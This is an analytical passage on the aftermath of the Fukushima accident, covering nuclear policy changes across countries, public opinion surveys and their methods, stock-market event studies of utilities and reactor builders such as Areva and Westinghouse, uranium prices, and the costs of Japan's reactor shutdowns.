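In *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, the political scientist Duane Bratt (2012) argued that the accident had strengthened existing tendencies. He put Japan, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Belgium in a phase-out group and 30 other countries in a group that kept or expanded nuclear power, then compared the groups' averages.

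| Average | Phase-out group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Public support for nuclear power, May 2011 | 30.0% | 39.4% |
| Nuclear share of electricity, 2011 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| Reactors in operation | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Freedom rating (1 is freest, 7 least free) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Bratt considers public opinion a good predictor, but the survey covered only four countries in the first group and 16 in the second, and the two groups' results overlap a great deal. Support for nuclear power was higher in Japan (41%) than in France (34%) or Mexico (18%). The survey also took place after the accident, so it partly measures how the public reacted.

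Bratt dismisses democracy as a predictor because many democracies kept their reactors. Yet every country in the phase-out group was a democracy, so democracy could be necessary for a phase-out without being sufficient. His groups also became outdated. Japan's government returned to nuclear power as official policy in 2014, and South Korea, which he had counted among the leading expanders, announced its phase-out in 2017.

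A larger comparison of 90 countries found that governments more accountable to their citizens were less likely to change their nuclear programmes, while governments in countries with more open media or greater political stability were more likely to do so. These results are hard to interpret because measures of accountability usually include press freedom, and a regression cannot easily separate two factors that overlap so much. At least two thirds of the countries also had no reactors to stop. The study also includes case studies of Germany and Japan, which show how institutions and national norms shaped two strong responses but cannot explain why most governments hardly responded.

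*Radioactive reversal*, a University of Delaware project, relates policy change in 49 countries to five factors, including energy security and public acceptance. It uses logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. If only five countries changed policy, as Bratt counted, there would be one case of change per factor, far too few for reliable estimates.

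### Separating the accident from earlier policy

The effect of the accident on a country is the difference between what its government did and what it would have done without the accident. Nobody can observe what it would have done, and there are no unaffected countries to compare it with, because every government learned of the accident at the same time.

Earlier policy makes the problem worse, because some countries might have decided on a phase-out even without the accident. In a hypothetical example, ten countries already have a strong movement for closing reactors and 20 do not. Without an accident, four of the ten and none of the 20 would decide on a phase-out within six years. After an accident, six of the ten and one of the 20 would do so. Seven countries would appear to have reacted to the accident, but it would have changed the outcome in only three. Taiwan might be a real case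 of a country that would have decided on a phase-out regardless, since a party opposed to nuclear power could well have won in 2016 without the accident.

Kingdon's theory suggests that an accident changes policy mainly where a movement is ready to use it. If so, the accident and the movement together caused the policy changes in countries with a history of opposition. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017) reached a similar view in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, which compares news reports, surveys, legislation and editorials from 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. They suggest that policy is more likely to change when intense protest matches public opinion and has the support of a major party. They also suggest that protest is more likely to be intense where opponents can draw on an existing debate and existing organisations.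 Both are hypotheses for later research to test.

Whether the accident reinforced a trend or reversed one also depends on the starting date. If the comparison starts in 2003, Germany and Belgium were already leaving nuclear power, and Fukushima returned them to that policy. But on 10 March 2011, the day before the earthquake, Germany had just extended the lives of its reactors, Belgium had promised to extend the lives of three, Switzerland planned to build replacements and Italy planned to return to nuclear power. All four governments then abandoned or suspended these policies. Bratt's argument works for these countries only if the older tendency is given more weight than the policy in place when the accident happened.

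Sweden is a useful comparison with Germany because, like Germany, it had weakened an old phase-out in 2010, when parliament narrowly voted to allow replacement reactors. Seven of its ten reactors were BWRs, a much larger share than in Germany. Yet after Fukushima the Swedish government announced that it would not reconsider the new law. In the survey that Bratt used, 50% of Swedes supported nuclear power, compared with 21% of Germans, and Sweden's governing coalition had won re-election only six months before the accident. This fits what Bernardi and colleagues propose, though a comparison of two countries cannot prove it. Sweden's policy later changed without another nuclear accident. A new government stopped work on replacement reactors after the 2014 election, and a cross-party agreement in 2016 allowed up to ten of them again.

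## What opinion surveys show

The poll Bratt used took place after the accident, so it cannot show how much opinion had changed in any country. Most countries had no recent, comparable poll from before March 2011.

### A poll that relied on memory

WIN-Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011) asked people to recall their views from before the earthquake. Between 21 March and 10 April 2011, interviewers in 47 countries asked about 36,000 people whether they favoured nuclear energy as a source of the world's electricity. They then asked whether people had heard about the earthquake and the radiation leak, and after that what they had thought of nuclear energy before the earthquake.

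In the 41 countries Latré and colleagues analysed, 51% of people remembered supporting nuclear energy before the accident, and 46.5% supported it when interviewed. The largest fall, 19 points, was in Iraq, which has no power reactors. People usually underestimate how much they have changed their minds, but the researchers expected these respondents to overestimate it because the interviewers had just reminded them of the accident.

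### Nearer to Japan or farther away

In *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) analysed the poll's answers from 42 countries and found that support fell more in countries farther from Japan. They suggested that people far away get less accurate information, which can make them more afraid. Latré and colleagues analysed the same poll but found that support fell more in countries near Japan, and also in countries that were building reactors.

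One reason for the disagreement is that the number of respondents is misleading. All South Koreans live at roughly the same distance from Fukushima, so interviewing another thousand of them adds almost nothing about the effect of distance. Latré and colleagues used a multilevel model, which groups people by country and in effect tests distance on 41 countries instead of 23,331 people. About 21% of the variation in support lay between countries. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the poll then gives only as much information about average support as

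23,331 / (1 + 568 × 0.21) ≈ 194

independent respondents, where 568 is one less than the average number of people per country. An analysis that ignores the clustering can easily find effects that don't exist. Latré and colleagues could not tell how Kim and colleagues had handled it.

The two teams also chose different countries. Kim and colleagues left out Germany and kept Morocco, where support had apparently risen by 20%. Latré and colleagues did the opposite, dropping Morocco as an outlier.

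The equations differed too. In simplified form, Latré and colleagues used

log-odds of support = a + b × After + c × Distance + d × After × Distance

where After is 0 for a person's remembered view and 1 for the current one. The coefficient c shows how support already varied with distance before the accident, and d shows whether the change varied with distance. According to Latré and colleagues, Kim and colleagues left out the term with c. But c was strongly negative (−1.66), because Western countries had been less supportive than Asian ones before the accident. Without that term, d has to account for this older gap as well as the change. That could make the accident's effect look larger in distant countries even if it was smaller there. With the term included, d was positive (0.52), meaning smaller falls farther away.

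Latré and colleagues' own result also depends on a few Asian countries where support fell sharply, such as China (14 points) and South Korea (12). When they removed China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, distance no longer had a significant effect. The effect of building reactors disappeared without China and Russia. The poll therefore shows a strong reaction in part of Asia, for which there are several possible reasons. People there were closer to any fallout, some of them live with similar earthquake or tsunami risks, and their governments were planning many new reactors. Support had also been very high (84% in China and 87% in South Korea), so it had more room to fall.

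*The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) compared polls from 2008–2010 with polls from 2011 in 28 countries, rather than relying on memory. Bauer had collected published polls from 60 countries over 25 years. Distance from the accident had no significant effect on the change in opinion unless the comparison included Japan. Outside Asia, then, distance is probably a poor guide to how opinion changed.

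### Surveys from before and after the accident

Bauer and colleagues measured acceptance as the share of supporters among people who gave an opinion:

acceptance = favour / (favour + oppose)

In polls from 23 countries between 1999 and 2012, the accident lowered this share by 9 to 10 percentage points, about twice the fall in the WIN-Gallup poll. Bauer and colleagues write that hindsight made people exaggerate how much they had changed their minds, but these averages show no sign of that. However, the two sets of countries differ. Bauer's database also covers only 18% of the possible combinations of country and year, mixes questions about nuclear power in general with questions about new plants, and keeps only the most favourable poll when a year has several. In Lithuania, the lead of supporters over opponents fell from +19 points to −80, probably more because of the polls than because opinion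 changed that much.

Surveys that follow the same people over time give clearer evidence. For *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) sent questionnaires to people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the accident, and in October 2011. The 463 people who answered all three times became moderately less accepting of nuclear power. But those who had been more favourable than others before the accident mostly remained so, and people's earlier attitudes strongly influenced how they judged future energy plans. This fits how the Swiss later voted, when they rejected a fast phase-out and accepted a ban on new reactors.

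The polling firm GlobeScan (2011) interviewed 23,231 people in 23 countries between July and September 2011. Respondents could choose to build more nuclear plants, to keep the existing ones but build no more, or to close them all as soon as possible. GlobeScan had asked the same question in 2005 in eight countries with nuclear plants, and the table shows seven of them.

| Country | Close all, 2005 | Close all, 2011 | Keep existing plants but build no more, 2011 |
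|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26% | 52% | 38% |
| Mexico | 23% | 43% | 39% |
| Russia | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Japan | 15% | 27% | 57% |
| France | 16% | 25% | 58% |
| Britain | 23% | 15% | 44% |
| United States | 20% | 14% | 44% |

In the eighth country, India, support for new plants fell by ten points to 23%, and nearly 40% of people had no opinion. Germany was the only one of the other seven where a majority wanted to close every plant quickly. The two polls were six years apart, so other events could account for some of the changes. But the question is more useful than WIN-Gallup's because it separates running reactors from new ones.

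British opinion of nuclear power barely changed after the accident. *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) compared surveys from 2005, 2010 and August 2011 and found that about a third of people viewed nuclear power favourably each time. The share wanting more nuclear power stations rose from 17% in 2010 to 23% in 2011, though some of that rise may be due to a switch from home interviews to an online survey. PoliticsHome's *Where was the Fukushima effect* reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by 37% to 26% in 2005, but by 2013 supporters led by 32% to 29%.

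### Trust in regulators

A person can support nuclear power and distrust its regulators, or the reverse. In Japan, Poortinga and Aoyagi found that only 19% of people thought the existing rules were sufficient to control nuclear power in 2007, before the accident. By July 2011 this had fallen to 9%. In Britain, confidence that the government regulated nuclear power adequately rose from 32% in 2005 to 41% in 2010. The 2011 survey did not repeat that question, but 31% were confident that Britain could handle a major accident at one of its plants.

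Trust in experts and the government also fell. *Dynamic development of public attitudes towards science policymaking* (2023) reports a dramatic drop in Japanese trust in science and technology experts just after the earthquake. *Public View of Nuclear Energy Today* (2019), by the Jakarta research institute ERIA, describes four surveys of 1,200 Japanese people each. The share who named the national government as their least trusted source on disasters rose from 23% in September 2010 to 59% in June 2011.

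By March 2013 that figure was back down to 33%. Over the same period, the share of people who wanted to close all reactors immediately rose from 13% to 31%, so a recovery of trust in what the government says doesn't automatically restore support for the reactors. The trust question was about disaster information in general, though, and confidence in the new nuclear regulator may have changed differently.

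Trust also fell outside Japan. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) compares surveys of people near China's Tianwan plant from August 2008 and from 30 March to 7 April 2011. On a five-point scale, average trust in the government fell from 3.15 to 2.81, while acceptance of nuclear power fell twice as far, from 3.34 to 2.65. Perceived risk changed most, rising from 2.82 to 4.62. Researchers who returned three years later found that trust and acceptance had partly recovered.

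### Tests of social amplification

If media coverage amplifies risk, people who take in more news should react more strongly, and two of the studies support this. Latré and colleagues found that support for nuclear power fell more among people with higher education than among those with little or none, which they attribute to educated people absorbing more from the media. Huang and colleagues found the same difference near Tianwan. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the alarm well, at least in these two surveys.

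Press freedom is a less useful test because the results of the three international studies differ. Kim and colleagues found that support fell more where governments controlled the media, figures from Bauer and colleagues suggest it fell less there, and Latré and colleagues found no general effect. Press freedom is also a crude measure of what a country's journalists wrote about Fukushima.

Kasperson and colleagues had argued that coverage of an accident revives memories of earlier ones. Bauer and colleagues tested a version of this idea. In the 11 countries with suitable polls, support for nuclear power fell most after Fukushima where it had fallen most after Chernobyl, with a correlation of 0.84. National memory could explain this, but so could anything else that lasted from 1986 to 2011, such as a strong anti-nuclear movement. The evidence is weaker for their other explanation, the growth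 in support between 1996 and 2010. Across all the countries with data, more growth went with a slightly smaller fall after Fukushima, but in two smaller groups it went with a larger one.

After the Fukushima accident, public attention to nuclear power in Japan faded much faster than opposition to it. Sun, Kurosaki and McLellan (2026), in *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan*, studied Google searches about nuclear plants in each Japanese prefecture from 2004 to 2024. In 2011 people searched more the closer they lived to Fukushima. Searches fell to half their peak within about a week, to a fifth within five weeks, and almost to normal within a year. In polls that Sun and colleagues cite, clear opposition to nuclear power rose from 20–30% before the accident to 70% some months after it. Constant publicity can't have kept people opposed, because most of them had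 stopped looking for information by 2012.

### Opinion up to 2026

Support has since recovered in all four of the countries with the most at stake, though the pollsters asked different questions in each.

In a February 2023 Asahi Shimbun poll in Japan, 51% of respondents favoured restarting idle reactors and 42% were against. It was the newspaper's first poll since the accident to find a majority for restarts. People who live near a plant can be much warier. When Niigata prefecture surveyed its residents in autumn 2025 about the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, 60% thought the conditions for a restart had not been met.

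German opinion turned towards nuclear power after the energy crisis of 2022. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, as the country's last three reactors closed, 59% thought the nuclear exit was wrong. Two years later, 55% favoured a return to nuclear power in an online survey by the market research firm Innofact.

Large majorities of South Koreans now support building more nuclear plants. Polls by Gallup Korea and RealMeter in January 2026 found 69.5% and 61.9% support, according to The Blue Roof's *Koreans Warm Up to Nuclear Power*. The climate and energy ministry commissioned both polls.

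In the United States, by contrast, Gallup's regular poll found the same level of support for nuclear energy, 57%, in early March 2011, days before the accident, and a year later. Support then fell to 44% in 2016, when oil and gas were cheap, and rose to 61% in 2025. Because the low point came five years after the accident, energy prices are a better explanation for it than Fukushima. Prices probably contributed to the recovery in the other three countries too.

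### Do people distinguish between reactors?

None of these surveys measured whether people felt differently about BWRs and PWRs, so their evidence on reactor types is indirect. WIN-Gallup asked whether people thought their own country's plants were secure against accidents, but that security depends on regulators and sites as much as on design.

After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose by more than 30% in Finland and Greece but hardly at all in the United States. Huang and colleagues cite a suggestion that Americans thought an accident in a Russian reactor had no relevance to their own. That would have been reasonable, since no American power plant used Chernobyl's RBMK design. But in 2011 the United States had 23 reactors with the same containment as Fukushima's, and the Gallup and GlobeScan figures still show no surge of opposition. Americans therefore seem to have distinguished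 between reactors by country more than by design.

Finland is similar. Acceptance there fell by only seven points, and Bauer and colleagues mention case studies in which Finns distinguished sharply between Finnish and Japanese technology. Yet two of Finland's four reactors were boiling water reactors, like those at Fukushima. Bauer and colleagues think that people often first respond to an accident elsewhere by insisting that their own machines are different and their own operators reliable.

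Although the reactors at Tianwan are PWRs, unlike those at Fukushima, the share of local residents opposed to having a nuclear plant in their city rose by 41 percentage points. In Taiwan, 66% of the 2,819 people surveyed in August 2011 thought their country managed nuclear safety worse than Japan did. They saw the accident mainly as a warning about management, a concern that a different type of reactor would not have addressed.

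People who blame a particular reactor for an accident may already have accepted nuclear power, since supporters have an obvious motive to blame the reactor rather than the technology. Poortinga and Aoyagi describe research after Chernobyl by the psychologist Richard Eiser and colleagues, who found that people's attitudes were closely related to whether they blamed that reactor and its operation or nuclear technology in general.

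Promises of better technology have had mixed effects on public support. In 2007, 41% of Japanese people said they would support new nuclear power stations if these were safer, but by July 2011 only 30% did. Sun and colleagues cite a later Japanese study in which people became more supportive of new plants when researchers described the plants as no longer requiring evacuation. People can judge that promise more easily than a type of containment because it describes what an accident would mean for those living nearby. The promise would help a new design more than an idle PWR.

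People also seem to care who owns a reactor. In the 2025 Niigata survey, nearly 70% of residents were worried about TEPCO running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, although the regulator had approved the reactors' design eight years earlier.

### Whether opinion led policy

Germany's moratorium came six days before the WIN-Gallup interviews began. The government acted on the opinion it expected, guided by years of polls showing that Germans disliked the lifetime extension. GlobeScan's chairman, Doug Miller, linked the 52% who wanted all plants closed as soon as possible to Merkel's new policy. But her law let nine reactors run for years, so it also fit the views of the 38% who would keep existing plants and build no more. German public opposition probably came before the change in policy, and the accident made that opposition urgent.

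Japan's reactors shut down faster than most people wanted. In the first post-accident survey that ERIA describes, 66% wanted to phase out nuclear power gradually and only 13% wanted to end it immediately. GlobeScan's poll in September 2011 also found that a majority favored keeping the existing plants. Demand for immediate closure grew mainly after the shutdown. According to ERIA, this was because people saw the country manage without nuclear electricity and concluded that it didn't need the reactors. The parliamentary commission's damning report in July 2012 may also have contributed.

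Governments could also ignore public opinion. In 2011, 43% of people in both Russia and Mexico wanted every nuclear plant closed as soon as possible, but neither government closed any. In France, 83% opposed new reactors, but construction of the one at Flamanville continued. Japan's government returned to nuclear power in 2014, years before polls showed a majority for restarts. Niigata's governor consented to the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa weeks after a prefectural survey had shown most residents unconvinced.

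South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, suggested on 21 January 2026 that the country should follow public opinion on new reactors, because the issue had become too political. The Blue Roof notes that one of his two predecessors had tried to phase out nuclear power and the other had revived it. When Lee spoke, his ministry already had the two polls showing clear majorities for building new reactors.

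## Share prices and the fate of reactor builders

Daily share prices give some evidence of how expectations changed from one day to the next after the accident, which surveys taken weeks or months later could not show. A utility's shareholders lose money if its reactors close early or need expensive changes, so its share price depends partly on what investors expect regulators and politicians to do.

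### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a share would have returned without a particular event and subtracts this from its actual return. The difference is the abnormal return. Betzer, Doumet and Rinne (2011), in *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth*, use a common version:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the whole market's return that day. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat. Betzer and colleagues estimated α and β from 200 trading days that ended about a month before the earthquake.

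Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility has an α of zero and a β of 0.8, and the market falls 5% on the day after an accident. The expected return is 0.8 × −5% = −4%. If the share actually falls 7%, its abnormal return is −3%. If the next two days bring abnormal returns of −2% and +1%, the cumulative abnormal return is −4%.

The next step is to check whether chance could explain the result. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.2%, a 3% fall is 2.5 standard deviations from zero. Chance alone would produce a movement that large on about one day in 80.

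Averaging over several utilities helps less than it seems to, because their returns tend to move together. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, found an average correlation of 0.72 between the abnormal returns of nine Japanese utilities. By the formula for clustered samples, nine equally volatile utilities with this correlation provide only as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.72) ≈ 1.3 independent companies. Both studies therefore used tests that account for the correlation.

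The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else happens at the same time. The earthquake was a surprise, but on Monday 14 March, the first trading day after it, investors were reacting to a possible meltdown, the damage to Japan's economy and the German moratorium all at once.

### Nuclear utilities in four countries

Ferstl and colleagues studied listed companies with at least 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Their model also accounts for each company's size and its ratio of book value to market value. They estimated the model on data from January 2008 to 10 March 2011, then added up abnormal returns over two separate periods.

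| Country | Companies | 14–18 March | 21 March–15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | −9.9% (significant at 1%) | −15.3% (significant at 1%) |
| Germany | 2 (E.ON and RWE) | −6.4% (significant at 10%) | +1.2% (not significant) |
| France | 1 (EDF) | −6.3% (significant at 10%) | +3.7% (not significant) |
| United States | 19 | −3.2% (not significant) | +1.3% (not significant) |

The German and French results are weak evidence because they rest on three companies and only just reach the loosest usual standard of significance. The American result doesn't prove that investors ignored the accident, since ordinary price variation could hide a small loss, but it does fit other evidence. Betzer and colleagues, who used a different model and sample, found American losses of 0.4% on 14 March and 1.5% after 20 trading days. *U.S. housing prices and the Fukushima nuclear accident* found that homes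 near American reactors did not lose value relative to others.

### Physical damage and expected policy

TEPCO, which owned the wrecked plant, had a cumulative abnormal return of −65% in the first week. Tohoku Electric, whose region the earthquake and tsunami struck, lost 15%. The other seven Japanese utilities had no such damage, so any loss in their value must reflect what investors expected to happen later.

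Kawashima and Takeda (2012), in *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices*, found that among utilities other than TEPCO, the share prices of those with nuclear plants fell more sharply than those of utilities without. But investors did not seem to care whether a company's reactors were of the same type as Fukushima's.

Ferstl and colleagues' daily figures give the same impression. Over the two periods together, the four companies that had only PWRs (Kansai, Kyushu, Hokkaido and Shikoku) lost an average of about 11%. The three with BWRs outside the disaster area (Chubu, Hokuriku and Chugoku) lost about 9%. The difference means little with so few companies, but there is no sign that owning PWRs protected a company's share price. Investors' similar treatment of the two groups was sound as a forecast for the next year, because the PWRs stopped along with the BWRs.

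Investors may also have feared that other utilities would have to help pay for the accident. On 13 April, news spread that TEPCO's liability might be capped and that other utilities might contribute to compensation. TEPCO's abnormal return that day was +11.4%, while those of the eight other utilities were all negative, between −2.1% and −4.2%. Since nothing had changed at any reactor, this is unusually direct evidence that an accident can affect reactors of other designs through their owners' finances.

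*Contagion effects in the electric utility industry following the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Basse Mama and Bassen, 2013) found that European utilities with conventional plants suffered small, brief falls in share price, while the shock to Japanese utilities seemed long-lasting. Permission to operate still affected share prices 13 years after the accident. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Tohoku Electric's shares jumped by as much as 12% in a day when the company finished the safety work required at Onagawa 2.

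### Pricing the German decision

Betzer and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of Germany's moratorium rather than of the accident. On 14 March E.ON, RWE and EnBW had an average abnormal return of −3.3%, and their combined market value fell by €4.4 billion. German renewable energy companies gained 11.1%. Betzer and colleagues attribute these returns to the moratorium, but they also report that the government announced it at 4:05 p.m. By then investors had been trading on the news from Japan all day, so daily prices don't show how much of the change came from the moratorium and how much from the accident.

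They also conclude that German losses and gains almost cancelled out, since after 20 trading days the nuclear companies had lost €2.1 billion in market value and the renewable ones had gained €1.9 billion. This depends on the date chosen, because after five days the nuclear companies had lost €6.8 billion and the renewable ones had gained €1.2 billion. The figures are unadjusted changes in market value, so they include the general recovery of share prices in late March.

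The comparison with neighbouring countries is more useful. Over the same 20 days, shares in Swiss utilities fell 16% after the government stopped plans for new reactors. Shares in Austrian utilities, which had no nuclear plants and could sell electricity to Germany, rose almost 16%. Investors' expectations about nuclear policy explain both results well.

France is harder to explain, because shares in its utilities fell 5.6% although the president promised not to change course. Part of the fall was probably unrelated to nuclear safety. Ferstl and colleagues found that EDF's shares fell by nearly 6% on 5 and 6 April, when the government announced a policy of low energy prices. They excluded those two days from their analysis, but the 20-day figure from Betzer and colleagues includes them.

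Lopatta and Kaspereit (2014) tested both explanations on an international sample in *The cross-section of returns, benchmark model parameters, and idiosyncratic volatility*. Companies in countries where the accident prompted more regulatory action had lower returns, but a company's reliance on nuclear power mattered more than where it was based. Investors may have thought that policy could tighten anywhere, or raised their estimate of the risk of an accident.

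A fall in a company's share price does not show whether investors expect reactor closures or stricter safety requirements, because it reflects both the probability of a loss and its size. If closing its reactors would cost a company 20% of its value, a 3% fall could mean that investors think closure has become 15 percentage points more likely, or that they are certain of new safety requirements costing 3% of its value. Closures may also partly benefit reactor owners such as E.ON and RWE, whose coal and gas plants would earn more if electricity became scarcer.

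### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The 1979 accident offers another test of whether reactor design mattered to investors, because the NRC singled out reactors of the same make, Babcock & Wilcox. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) studied 83 American utilities. It found an average loss of 4% after five weeks, according to *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005). Companies with at least 20% nuclear capacity lost 6.6%, and those with Babcock & Wilcox reactors lost only slightly more, 6.9%. The five weeks ended just before the NRC ordered the shutdowns of May 1979, so investors either did not expect the shutdowns or rightly thought they would be short.

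Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) disagree. In *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, they found a negligible effect on utilities other than the plant's owner. After allowing for changes in risk, they found no significant abnormal return even for the owner, which had cut its dividend and warned of bankruptcy. Their test failed to detect this obvious loss, so it was not sensitive enough to rule out smaller ones. They tested for a change in average weekly returns over more than a year, and a single fall of 5% spread over 60 weeks comes to less than 0.1% a week.

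Chernobyl shows the effect of expected policy on share prices more clearly, because no American power plant used its reactor design, the RBMK. Aktar studied 99 American utilities and found an average loss of 2.1% over three days. Those with no nuclear plants lost almost nothing, and those with more than 40% nuclear capacity lost 2.6%. The largest losses were at companies that were still building reactors (4.5%) or already had trouble with regulators (5.6%). Some of the worst affected were partners in Seabrook, a New Hampshire plant that could not open because of a dispute over evacuation plans. Chernobyl made those plans harder to get approved.

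*The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices* (Fields and Janjigian, 1989) also found that the shares of American nuclear utilities lost more than those of other utilities over 20 days. Chernobyl's effect on American shares is thus better established than Fukushima's, for which the estimate is no smaller but far less certain. If the reaction was weaker in 2011, one reason might be that few American utilities were still building reactors. The utilities that were building them had been the most exposed in 1986.

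### Siemens

Companies that build reactors depend on orders placed over many years, so a few weeks of share prices are a poor measure of how the accident affected them. The accident is most directly linked to the fate of Siemens, which had built all 17 reactors that Germany was running in 2011. That September its chief executive, Peter Löscher, said the company would leave the nuclear business in response to the clear position of German society and politics.

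But Siemens had little nuclear business left to give up. In 2001 it had put its reactor division into a joint venture with a French company that became part of Areva, keeping a 34% share. In January 2009 it announced that it would leave the venture, and soon afterwards it planned a new one with Russia's Rosatom. An arbitration tribunal ruled in May 2011 that the Rosatom plan had broken Siemens's agreement with Areva, and ordered Siemens to pay €648 million. The accident and the German phase-out ended the Rosatom plan, but neither caused the split from Areva, which Siemens had announced two years earlier. Siemens kept making turbines that nuclear plants can use, and its former energy division, independent since 2020, still makes them.

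### Areva

Areva, a group controlled by the French state, mined uranium, made fuel and built reactors. Its troubles began in Finland, where in 2003 it agreed to build Olkiluoto 3, the first of a new type of large PWR, for a fixed price of about €3 billion. The reactor was due in 2009 but did not enter regular service until 2023. By the end of 2010, before the accident, Areva had set aside around €2.6 billion for losses on the project.

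Areva had also paid about $2.5 billion in 2007, when uranium was near its highest price ever, for UraMin, a company with deposits in Africa. The deposits turned out to hold much less usable uranium than Areva had thought. Areva wrote off about €1.9 billion of UraMin's value in 2010 and 2011, most of it in 2011, when Areva lost €2.4 billion overall.

Areva's customers cancelled about €460 million of orders in the first months after Fukushima, roughly 1% of its order book. The later effect was larger, because idle Japanese reactors needed no fuel and the price of uranium fell. The weaker uranium market contributed to write-downs in 2014, when Areva lost €4.8 billion. But the Olkiluoto reactor project in Finland and the purchase of the mining company UraMin had already cost Areva about €4.5 billion by the end of 2011, as much as the French state put into its rescue in 2017. Areva would probably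 have needed help without the accident, though perhaps later and on a smaller scale.

EDF took control of the reactor business, now called Framatome, at the end of 2017. The mining and fuel business became Orano, which the state still mostly owns.

### Westinghouse and Toshiba

In 2006, Toshiba, which had supplied some of the Fukushima reactors, led the $5.4 billion purchase of the American reactor builder Westinghouse. It was betting on dozens of orders for the AP1000, a new PWR that can cool itself for three days without power. By 2017, only eight AP1000s were under construction, four in China and four in the United States, even though the cooling feature should have been attractive after Fukushima.

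Cheap gas had weakened the American market for new reactors before the accident. The benchmark gas price fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $4.50 in 2010, as companies learned to extract gas from shale. But Fukushima helped to end one of Toshiba's other projects, a pair of BWRs in Texas in which TEPCO had agreed to invest. The main American partner, NRG, withdrew in April 2011.

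The four American AP1000s, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the Summer plant in South Carolina, bankrupted Westinghouse. Building began before the detailed design was complete, and suppliers delivered faulty or late components. At the end of 2015 Westinghouse bought the construction firm working on both sites, hoping to end the two companies' disputes over who should pay for the overruns, but it took on the costs instead. Toshiba announced a write-down of about $6.3 billion in February 2017, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy on 29 March.

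Toshiba lost ¥966 billion that financial year. Already weakened by a 2015 accounting scandal, it had to sell most of its valuable memory-chip business. The NRC's post-Fukushima requirements contributed little to these troubles. The accident did more harm by reducing reactor orders, since a company with dozens of sales could have absorbed a loss on the first few. However, low gas prices and high construction costs would have deterred many American buyers anyway.

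The owners of Summer abandoned its two reactors in July 2017, while Vogtle's second AP1000 entered service in 2024. Brookfield, a Canadian investment group, and the uranium producer Cameco have owned Westinghouse since 2023. In October 2025 they agreed with the US government on a plan for at least $80 billion of new reactors. Toshiba left the stock exchange in December 2023 after a group of Japanese investors bought it.

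### Uranium

The price of uranium reached about $136 a pound in 2007 and fell to around $40 by early 2010. It was recovering before the earthquake, largely because buyers expected China to build many reactors. Within days of the earthquake it dropped from about $67 to $60 or less, and it ended 2011 just above $50. No mine was damaged and little fuel was lost, so the initial drop must have come from lower expectations of demand.

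The uranium price kept falling, to about $18 a pound in late 2016, and both the Fukushima accident and the mining companies contributed to the decline. Before the accident, Japan's reactors had used roughly 8,000 tonnes of uranium a year, about 12% of world demand. But Kazakhstan, the largest producer, increased its annual output by nearly 7,000 tonnes between 2010 and 2016, although prices were falling for most of that time. Japanese utilities also kept receiving fuel under old contracts and built up stocks, which discouraged new purchases.

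The price recovered after producers cut output and investment funds began to buy, and it passed $100 in January 2024. It began 2026 at a little over $80, which was higher than just before the earthquake but lower after adjusting for inflation.

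## What the shutdowns cost and whether they were an overreaction

Reactor owners and their shareholders paid only part of the cost of the shutdowns. Households also faced higher electricity prices and dirtier air, and economists have estimated how many people in Japan and Germany died as a result. For both countries, the claim in the published paper is weaker than the one in the draft that first attracted attention.

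### Electricity prices and cold weather in Japan

Replacing the lost nuclear power with imported fuel cost Japan about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national income. Until 2016, households had to buy electricity from their regional company, and the industry ministry had to approve its rates. Before the shutdowns, reactors had supplied 44% of electricity in the Hokkaido and Kansai regions, 28% in the Tokyo region, 3% in Chugoku and none in Okinawa. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, but by only 15% in Chugoku and 14% in Okinawa.

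Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used these differences as a natural experiment. They had monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population. Prices rose in every city, so they compared cities that had large increases with cities that had smaller or later ones. They also controlled for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for anything that affected every city in the same month.

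Their argument has three steps:

1. A 10% price increase reduced household electricity use by about 3%, with a delay of two months because people respond to their bills. The effect was clear in winter and statistically insignificant in summer.
2. Each extra hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C.
3. A 10% price increase raised that figure by about 0.01 percentage points, or roughly a third. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease accounted for most of the clear effect.

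The link is plausible because most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. Applying these estimates to the actual price increases gives 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Neidell and colleagues scale this up by population to more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

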